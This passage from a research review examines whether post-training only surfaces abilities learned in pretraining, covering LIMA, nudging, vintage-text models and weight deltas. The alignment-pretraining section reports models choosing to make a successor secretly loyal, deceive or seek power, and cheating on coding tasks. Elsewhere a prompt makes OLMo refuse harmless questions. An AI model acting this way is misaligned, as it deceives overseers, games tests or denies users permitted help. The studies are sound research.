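where p_rules is proportional to e raised to the token's total score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A score of −5 therefore makes a token about 150 times less likely relative to one with a score of 0. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 50% and "The" 10%, the rules make "The" about 30 times as likely as "I". After 100 tokens, the end token has a score of 6, which multiplies its relative probability by about 400.

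With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned model, about as many as the best single-task model. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, 14.3% without the one about repetition and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the base model must have supplied all of the connection between question and answer. However, people chose the rules and their weights after trying them on 56 validation prompts. The paper describes only one of its three sample answers, about how to play kickball, as really good.

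At a win rate of 24.4%, the judge still preferred the tuned model about three times in four, so LIMA's examples taught Llama 2 7B considerably more than when to stop and which words to avoid. Even a 50% win rate would be a modest achievement, because Llama 2 7B tuned on LIMA's data was far behind GPT-4 Turbo in Zhao and colleagues' earlier tests. These experiments explain how a base model becomes a passable assistant, but they provide little evidence about what makes a very good one.

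Kung and Peng (2023) showed how much format alone can raise a score. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, they tuned T5, a small Google model, on hundreds of language tasks. With one training example per task, its accuracy on unfamiliar classification tasks rose from 13% to 43%, about the same as picking at random from the allowed labels (42.6%). Nearly all of the improvement came from the rise in the share of answers that were valid labels, from 27% to 97%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so more data did teach the model something beyond the format.

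Kung and Peng also found that removing most of the task descriptions from training hardly affected the results. Later models make more use of instructions. Alpaca's score on tasks that require writing fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the researchers removed the descriptions from its tests.

### Borrowing tokens from a small assistant

Hewitt and colleagues' chess analogy raises the question of how to find the few tokens that need changing. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that they tend to be where the base model is uncertain. In one comparison, between Llama 2 70B and its chat version on GSM8K, the base model gave every candidate token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the shifted ones.

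In their method, a large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. A much smaller assistant model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues. The small model also determines where the response ends. It contributes about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and connecting words. The table gives average scores on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

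| Base model | Base model alone | Small assistant alone | URIAL | Nudging | Official assistant of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

URIAL's prompt made OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse to answer, so it did worse than with no examples. But URIAL scored about as well as nudging on everyday open-ended requests for all three models. A prompt that makes a base model sound like an assistant can evidently still make it do worse on questions with a right answer.

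Using a larger assistant to supply the words made little difference, but using a larger base model improved the scores substantially. This fits the view that ability comes mostly from pretraining. But the small assistant was itself tuned, so nudging shows that a large model can benefit from a small model's tuning, not that tuning is unnecessary. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 27B reached 74.6% with nudging, compared with 85.4% for the official assistant version of the same model. Fei and colleagues leave open how well the method handles complex instructions and how it compares with newer post-training aimed at mathematics and coding.

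A base model can also judge answers for its own training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. It trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

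This goes further than the ranking test because the model had to compare two answers to the same request. But the intervention was large, since each assistant trained on 250,000 episodes. A base model from 2025 may also have learned what a helpful answer looks like from assistant conversations in its pretraining data.

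## Had the base models already seen assistant text?

A base model that follows instructions after a three-example prompt or a few hand-written rules must have already learned what an answer looks like. It may have learned this from ordinary writing, such as forum threads and letters, or from the replies of AI assistants. People have posted ChatGPT's replies online since its release in November 2022, so newer collections of web text contain many of them. Developers also deliberately add instruction data before post-training. A base model trained on such data has already practised answering instructions, and fine-tuning on a thousand examples may only restore that behaviour. The success of the fine-tuning would then be poor evidence about what a model learns from ordinary writing.

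This doesn't refute the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and filling pretraining with instruction data would make that more true. But it would make the claim less interesting, because a small round of instruction tuning would work only after a huge one. The objection mostly doesn't apply to LIMA, because its base model's web data predates ChatGPT, though it included billions of tokens of Stack Exchange answers.

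### Instruction data before post-training

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes the data for this stage as general text mixed with more specialised material, often code, mathematics and instruction-formatted examples. The resulting model is usually still called a base model.

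These datasets are far larger than LIMA's. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used 73.1 billion tokens of midtraining data to prepare models for work as software agents, less than half as many as an earlier open recipe. Kodama and Oda (2026), in *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, assembled 130 million instruction-response examples in English and Japanese. These total 92 to 95 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer, which is more than 120,000 times as many as LIMA's dataset contains.

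Kodama and Oda continued training four small base models on mixtures of this instruction data and raw text, then graded them on MT-Bench with GPT-4o as judge. Models that got only raw text scored very low. Scores improved most when the share of instruction data rose from 0% to 20%, and levelled off when it reached about 80%. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same million or so examples, and the models that had seen more instruction data in the earlier stage still did better. So fine-tuning on about a thousand times as many examples as LIMA used didn't fully make up for the missing data. The models had only one to two billion weights, and larger ones might need less instruction data.

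The study also shows how hard it is to find a base model trained without instruction data. The developers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, two of the four models, don't disclose their pretraining data, so Kodama and Oda couldn't tell whether it already contained instructions. They trained their own model so they would know what data went into it, but they acknowledge that even this data may contain a few instruction pairs.

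One controlled experiment suggests otherwise. Liu and colleagues pretrained models with up to a billion weights on web text and fine-tuned them on LIMA's data. For some of the models, 5% of the data in the later part of pretraining came from Flan, an instruction dataset. The largest model's loss on held-out LIMA examples was 3.316 with or without Flan. But Flan consists mostly of short academic tasks, unlike LIMA's long answers. Loss is also a questionable measure here, because LIMA's own answers improved while its loss on held-out text got worse. The result suggests that instruction data in general may not help much with chat, and that the kind of data matters.

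### Refusals in base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests even without being trained as assistants. On 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat versions refused 3% of harmless requests. These rates count only replies that open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so they may be too low.

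Qwen and Gemma came out after ChatGPT and could have picked up its refusals from the web. LLaMA 1 couldn't have, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests, although more bluntly than its chat version. Ordinary text includes people declining requests, which is probably enough for a base model to learn to refuse some of them. Assistant transcripts may explain why newer base models refuse the way an assistant does.

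### Training on the test task

Instruction data in pretraining can also distort comparisons between base models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the problem "training on the test task". A model is trained on many questions of the same kind as the test's, or its developers choose the pretraining mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from cheating because the model is not trained on the test's own questions. The paper's examples include Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo, whose pretraining contained instruction data, and Gemma and Llama 3, whose developers tuned the data mixture against benchmarks.

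The team tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted each benchmark's scores with

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The remedy was to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K.

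| Comparison | MMLU lead (points) | GSM8K lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after the same task data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models given task data over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after both get more task data | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead vanished once all the models had trained on task data, and training some of the older models on that data recreated a lead of about the same size. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but they gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with the options listed.

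This makes some of the earlier results on small datasets harder to interpret. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen 3B scored far higher than Llama 2 13B on GSM8K before any tuning. Much of that lead may come from training on similar problems, so the effects of LIMA's data on the two models aren't directly comparable.

Training every model on 600,000 examples first works for ranking base models, but it can't settle whether a thousand examples are enough to make an assistant. After that much training, the effect of so small a dataset on its own can't be measured. Measuring it requires a base model that has never seen assistant text. OLMo 7B, which Hewitt and colleagues used as a control, comes closer than most because its developers hadn't deliberately added instruction data. Models trained only on old books and newspapers come closer still.

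### A model trained on text from before 1931

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. In September 2026, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of this kind. Some later text got through the filters, and the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Chat transcripts are less likely to have got through, because they would be much harder to mistake for old documents.

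The team avoided existing instruction datasets, which would have brought in modern facts and modern ideas of how a chatbot should behave. Its post-training had three stages:

1. The team extracted instruction-response pairs from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias, and fine-tuned the base model on them. The announcement doesn't give the number of pairs.
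2. The model then answered synthetic prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The training method, online direct preference optimisation, makes the responses a judge prefers more probable relative to the ones it rejects. Over this stage the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. A last round of supervised fine-tuning used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

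If the team had stopped after the first stage, talkie would be an excellent test of the hypothesis. The rating of 2.0 at the start of the second stage suggests that the old manuals alone produced a poor assistant, at least by a modern judge's standards. It improved through feedback from a model that had itself been through extensive post-training. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", a habit it can't have learned from etiquette manuals. Levine and colleagues accept that such feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use vintage base models as judges in future.

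The evidence still has some value despite the preference stage, because the judge could only choose among responses that talkie had written. The model must have been able to produce the better ones at least occasionally. But we can't conclude from the finished assistant that a small set of examples was enough. The assistant also isn't especially strong. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that the tuned version seems to struggle with complex questions, even ones that ask it to fill in a blank, though it beat GPT-4o, as well as other open-weight models, at writing passages for a given historical setting.

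Levine and colleagues also trained a twin model on modern web text, using the same architecture and training compute. The twin did better on standard benchmarks. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on knowledge, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Bad scans may account for some of the remaining gap. In a separate test, models trained on machine-read pages learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

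These comparisons involve only the base models. Tuning both twins on the same thousand examples would show much more directly how far modern web text helps, but the announcement reports no such test. In the closest test, *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned both talkie and a web-trained counterpart on 100,000 recorded sessions of an agent repairing software. Talkie then solved 4.48% of 446 real programming problems and the counterpart 5.75%, a gap small enough to be noise. Both scores are very low, but talkie's pretraining contained no computer programs, so the fine-tuning must have taught it most of what it used. This is evidence about what fine-tuning can add with a hundred times as many examples as LIMA used, each of them a whole working session.

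### LIMA's recipe on a model from 1913

A closer copy of the LIMA experiment came two months after talkie. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913. Following LIMA, they then tuned it for 15 epochs on 1,030 examples, including 30 dialogues. They did not use a preference stage.

To keep modern language out, the team built each response from an old source document. A response could use only words from its source passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the matching instructions, and people checked them. For comparison, the team tuned a second copy of the base model on 287,860 examples of the same kind.

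The result was an assistant, though a weak one. On 376 everyday requests that a model from the period could plausibly answer, GPT-4o-mini preferred the version tuned on 1,030 examples to GPT-1900, another historical model, 46.5% of the time. It preferred the version tuned on 287,860 examples to GPT-1900 42.0% of the time, and the difference could be chance. GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size, but it learned from responses that a modern model had written freely. On IFEval's checkable instructions, the small-data version did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures. The large-data version did significantly worse on only one, so the extra examples may have helped with precise instructions.

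Luo and colleagues also asked each model about historical events from before its cutoff. The strict score requires the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed score requires only the detail.

| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |
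| Talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Talkie, after all post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% |

This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. A thousand examples can't have covered more than a few of these 576 events, yet the share for which TypewriterLM could give a correct detail more than tripled. Using nearly 300 times as many examples didn't raise that share further, though it helped with dates. The model had evidently learned the facts from its old books but hadn't learned to give them in answer to a question. Talkie improved much more, but its result is harder to interpret because its conversations with Claude could have taught it some facts about the period before 1931.

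Both models learned from text that contained questions and answers. Old books include catechisms, parliamentary debates and recipes, and the researchers took their tuning data from such sources. The two projects do remove modern assistant text, and without it a small fine-tune still produces a model that answers, though not very well.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

If pretraining supplies the material from which tuning makes an assistant, then changing the text about AI in the pretraining data should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on data that differed only in its text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one set of these texts and deceives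 people or seeks power in the other.

The team then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, such as making the successor secretly loyal to the assistant. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

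| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The models then went through identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples added. This difference remained even though the fine-tuning set was two thousand times the size of LIMA's. Adding the good examples only in the last billion tokens of training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also did better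 after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

These are two-option questions, and the team had the budget for only one pretraining run per condition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on the good examples, another on the bad ones and a third on neither, then put all three through reasoning training with no safety data. The copies ranked as expected on the scenario questions, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored alike, and both matched or beat the third. In agent tasks, such as coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

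OpenAI suggests that training on text about either kind of misbehaviour may make it more salient, so later training corrects it more efficiently. It also says that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. So far, there is good evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's choices on questions close to that text, but only weak evidence that it does so in the work assistants actually do.

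## How small and how transferable is the change in the weights?

If fine-tuning mostly selects behaviour that a base model already has, it might need to change the weights only slightly. Anyone can check this when a developer releases a model both before and after tuning, by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The result is the weight delta:

δ = θ_tuned − θ_base

The change in the weights, or delta, has one entry for each weight in the model. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that most entries were smaller than 0.002 in several models that other teams had tuned from Llama 2 13B. They then tested how much of the delta a model can lose before it gets worse.

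### Dropping most of the entries

DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of the weight change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.02, so its average value is still 0.002. A layer's output adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so the errors partly cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same averaging argument to explain why the model's loss barely changes.

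The 70B version of WizardMath, a family of Llama 2 models tuned for mathematics, still did well on GSM8K after Yu and colleagues dropped 99% of its delta. The 7B and 13B versions couldn't lose that much, but most of the models tested could lose 90% with little harm. Without the rescaling step, dropping even 30% or 40% of the entries noticeably hurt performance.

Dropping entries at random usually worked better than dropping the smallest ones. This suggests that what the model learned in tuning is spread over many small changes rather than concentrated in a few large ones.

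DARE fails when the delta's entries are large, because the noise it adds to each entry grows in proportion to that entry. For an entry δ, the noise has a standard deviation of |δ| · √(p / (1 − p)), which is three times the size of the entry at a drop rate of p = 0.9. The programming model WizardCoder was tuned from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, mostly of code. WizardCoder's entries are usually within 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, but often above 0.01 when measured from Llama 2. In the latter case, dropping just 10% of them cut the model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 63.4% to zero.

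Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unlocks existing abilities rather than introducing new ones. They point out that setting 10% of the tuned weights to zero, instead of 10% of the delta, cut WizardMath 13B's GSM8K score from 64.2% to 0.4%. This is weak support for their conclusion, because removing a tenth of all the weights damages nearly everything the network computes, including anything it learned in fine-tuning.

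### Keeping only the signs

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, keep every entry but reduce it to one bit. For each weight matrix, they replace the delta Δ with

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ),

where α is the average size of the matrix's entries. If a tiny matrix had the entries 0.001, −0.003, 0.002 and −0.002, α would be 0.002 and the compressed entries would be 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The method then adjusts the scales, one number per matrix, so that the compressed model's outputs match the tuned model's on 800 short passages of ordinary web text.

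BitDelta shrinks the delta for Llama 2 7B Chat from 13.48 GB to 1.24 GB. The table compares BitDelta with low-rank approximations of the same delta, which the next part explains. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that people and models may answer by repeating common misconceptions.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6 | 39.0 | not reported |
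| Chat, full delta | 22.7 | 45.3 | 6.56 |
| BitDelta, before adjusting the scales | 18.3 | 41.1 | 6.31 |
| BitDelta | 20.2 | 45.0 | 6.47 |
| Low-rank approximation, rank 16 | 5.1 | 42.4 | 4.99 |
| Low-rank approximation, rank 128 | 11.8 | 43.3 | 5.85 |

BitDelta keeps nearly all of the chat model's conversational quality and about 94% of its gain on TruthfulQA, but only about 73% of its gain on GSM8K. Adjusting the scales matters a great deal. Before the adjustment, the compressed Llama 2 70B Chat scored lower on TruthfulQA than the base model (41.6 against 44.8). A compressed version of Zephyr, another assistant, did not follow a request for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words until the team adjusted its scales.

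### Low-rank updates

LoRA makes the update small during training. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank r = 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% as many as W. An adapter is the full set of these thin matrices for a model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-16 adapter for Qwen3 1.7B has 17.4 million numbers and takes up 35 MB.

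LoRA's success on many tasks shows that a low-rank update can be enough, but not that full fine-tuning produces one. Liu and colleagues found that the deltas from full fine-tuning have a fairly high rank, so even the best low-rank approximation has a large error. At rank 128, the approximation takes as much memory as BitDelta, but it scored much lower than BitDelta on MT-Bench and lower than the base model on GSM8K. A low-rank solution might still exist, because LoRA trains within the low-rank limit from the start, while the approximation compresses an update that was trained without it. However, Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, so a low-rank update may be too restrictive for some skills.

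These results involve three different properties:

- **Sparse** means that most entries are zero. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is sparse, but has the highest possible rank.
- **Low-rank** means that the matrix is a product of two thin ones. A matrix filled entirely with ones has rank 1, but none of its entries is zero.
- **Redundant** means that the model can do without many of the entries, whichever ones they are.

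Full fine-tuning usually produces a redundant delta. DARE makes it sparse afterwards, and BitDelta leaves it dense but stores each entry crudely.

### A small delta can change a lot

None of this proves that tuning changed the model's abilities only slightly, because many small changes can add up. Suppose a unit has 4,096 inputs of size 1, and each of its weights moves by 0.002 in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by about 8.2. If that output is a token's score in the last layer, the token's odds become about 3,600 times higher. Real changes don't line up perfectly, but training does push the weights in a coordinated direction.

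WizardMath 13B, for example, has a small, redundant delta and solves 64.2% of GSM8K problems, while its base model, Llama 2 13B, solved 22.7% in the BitDelta tests. The two tests used different prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 points.

The size of a delta also doesn't show how much of the resulting ability already existed. A one-character correction can make a long program work, but the length of the correction doesn't measure the program's usefulness. Compressing a delta to even one bit per weight leaves it unclear how much information the delta holds, since that is still room for far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples contain.

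### Adding a delta to another model

A stronger test of what a delta contains is to add it to a model that it didn't come from. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, did this to build assistants in languages other than English. They took Llama 2 13B, continued its pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, and added the delta between Llama 2 Chat and the original base model:

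θ_new = θ_further-pretrained + (θ_chat − θ_base)

The addition needs no further training. The table compares it with fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese instruction examples. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged whether replies to prompts about insults were safe.

| How the team made the assistant | Score | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then Chinese examples | 6.13 | 66.0% |
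| Chinese pretraining, plus the chat delta | 7.03 | 13.5% |
| Chinese pretraining, then Chinese examples, plus the chat delta | 7.37 | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese pretraining and examples | 6.46 | 13.0% |

The delta alone did better than training on 80,000 examples, perhaps because it reflects Meta's much more extensive post-training, including RLHF. Adding it at the end also worked better than starting from the chat model, which seems to have lost some of its conversational ability in the later training. The method worked for a Korean version of Llama 2 (6.08, compared with 4.15 after ordinary fine-tuning) and for a Chinese model based on Mistral 7B. As the team acknowledges, automatic judges gave all of these scores.

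A delta can also transfer unwanted habits. When Huang and colleagues added the chat delta to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, the model answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese, often replying in English instead. Adding the delta at half strength raised this to 99.9%, but the model's score for following instructions fell from 7.07 to 4.61. Half strength worked well only on a version that had already been through Chinese fine-tuning, which scored 7.89 and always answered in Chinese. The delta evidently carried both the tendency to reply in English and the ability to follow instructions, so scaling it down weakened both.

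### From one release to the next

Developers often release a new base model soon after an old one, and repeating the post-training is expensive. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, swapped the deltas of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a base model's own delta to it gives Instruct, Meta's official assistant version. MATH is a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

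| Base model | Delta | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | none | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 | from 3.0 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.0 | from 3.1 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | from 3.1 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

Adding the older delta to the Llama 3.1 base model made it follow instructions better than Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own assistant version. On MATH, the two base models score about the same. Both score around 29% with the older delta and between 45% and 50% with the newer one. Most of Llama 3.1 Instruct's advantage in competition mathematics therefore came from post-training, and adding the newer delta transferred it to the older base model. The delta clearly changes more than tone, though these results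 don't settle whether the base models already had the ability.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran a similar test on the 70B models. Llama 3.1 with Llama 3's delta reached about 95% of the average performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MATH, however, it scored only 49.8, compared with 66.2 for Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was almost the same as the older Instruct model's score. The team could predict a combined model's score by adding the gain that the old base model got from its delta to the new base model's score. These predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores.

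The same researchers also tested whether a model retains new knowledge after the delta is added. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about a subject new to the model, then added the existing Instruct delta. The resulting model answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the ordinary Instruct model answered none. The further pretraining supplied the facts and the delta supplied the ability to answer questions, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. However, the 8B model's programming score fell from 69.5% to 60.4%.

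Deltas from different kinds of post-training point in different directions, so there doesn't seem to be a single direction that turns any Llama base model into an assistant. Cao and colleagues found that the deltas of Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct were noticeably similar, but the delta of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was nearly at right angles to both. Two random vectors with billions of entries would also be nearly at right angles, so the similarity between the two Instruct deltas is the more informative result.

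### When transfer fails

Addition can only work if a weight in a given position has a similar function in both models. The models must have the same architecture, so that their weights match up one to one. They must also have been trained from a common set of earlier weights, because networks that start from different random weights can place the same functions in different positions. Further training mustn't have moved the two base models' weights too far apart.

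Lin and colleagues measured the effect of drift using five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each delta to the other checkpoints. The table shows the results for the last checkpoint, from the end of midtraining.

| Source of the delta | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5 |
| Pretraining, 300,000 steps | 19.6 |
| Pretraining, 600,000 steps | 17.3 |
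| End of pretraining, 929,000 steps | 70.3 |
| Midtraining, 6,000 steps | 77.1 |
| The last checkpoint itself | 75.5 |

A delta from a nearby checkpoint worked slightly better than the model's own, but one from early in pretraining destroyed most of the model's ability in mathematics. Fine-tuning the worst-affected versions on the same mathematics data repaired the damage. They then scored almost 79%, higher than a model fine-tuned without a delta.

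The researchers also suggest that a base model has to be strong before it can benefit from a transferred delta, because the early checkpoints gained little from any of the deltas. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's strength from the effect of the distance between checkpoints, since the early checkpoints were about 300,000 training steps apart and the last two only 6,000.

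In further tests on OLMo and Tülu models, Lin and colleagues also transferred the effects of preference training and reinforcement learning, so the tuning doesn't have to be supervised. Deltas for individual languages had mixed results. A delta from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 27.7% to 43.2%, but a delta for Sinhala brought no gain, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct.

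Newer methods try to relax these conditions. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a handful of labelled examples to find which direction each weight of the new model should move in, then masks the old delta accordingly. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) match the delta's effect on the model's internal activations, which lets them move it between models of different widths. These methods beat simply adding the old delta, but Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* that earlier transfer methods still fell significantly short of direct fine-tuning.

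Adapters can lose accuracy when copied to a new model, even one with the same architecture. *Heirloom* trained LoRA adapters to tag films the way individual users do, then copied them from Qwen3 4B to a later version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the new model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. The adapters couldn't be copied to the next generation, Qwen3.5, because the layers and vocabulary had changed. Instead, *Heirloom* used the old personalised model to label the user's films and trained a new adapter on those labels. On average, this came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's real tags.

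### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to test how deep the change goes is to restrict where it can happen. Chen and colleagues, whose safety and mathematics tests of LIMA came up earlier, allowed changes only in a model's output layer. A language model's other layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and the output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. The team froze everything except W and trained an addition to it,

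scores = (W + ΔW) · h,

so that the base model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible to the assistant version's. The base model still processes the text exactly as before, and only the final choice of words can change. The team calls whatever this recovers "superficial knowledge". The table gives the share of the assistant's improvement over the base model that the new output layer recovered, calculated from the reported scores.

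| Base model | Refusing harmful requests | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 74% | 38% |

Refusals are almost entirely superficial in this sense, and mathematics is much less so. In one example, a customer buys pastries costing \$204, \$160 and \$330. The base model with the new output layer set out the steps as neatly as the assistant and got each amount right, but added them up to \$894 instead of \$694. Consistent with this, the new layer removed nearly all of the difference in probabilities between the base model and the assistant over the first ten tokens of a response, but left more of it later on.

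The figures for GSM8K may be somewhat too high, because the team trained the output layer on 1,000 questions from the same benchmark. Qwen's share is also imprecise, because its assistant version was only 8.5 points better than the base model. Training only the output layer still involves about 131 million weights in Llama 2 7B, which matters for whether its effects should be called "superficial".

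Part of the change can also transfer between models. Chen and colleagues trained a version that takes the base model's token scores as input, so it works on any model with the same vocabulary. They trained it on Llama 2 7B and attached it to Llama 2 13B, which then gave no harmful responses with the worst rating and scored 16.8% on GSM8K, up from 6.6%. A small fine-tune had made Llama 2 7B Chat give such responses to 96% of harmful requests, and attaching the component cut that rate to 8%.

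### Which layers matter

The layers that change most in fine-tuning aren't necessarily the most important ones to change. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions tuned only by SFT, using Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2. The weights changed most near the output. In OLMo 2 13B, the last layer changed about twice as much as the early ones. The base and tuned models' internal representations also stayed very similar until the last layers, where they diverged sharply.

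The team then divided each model's layers into five equal blocks and trained LoRA adapters in only some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. With adapters in just one of the inner blocks, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. The 1B model scored 13.5% with adapters in only the top block, compared with 19% with adapters in every layer. This fits the finding that an output layer alone recovers much less of an assistant's mathematical ability than of its refusal behavior.

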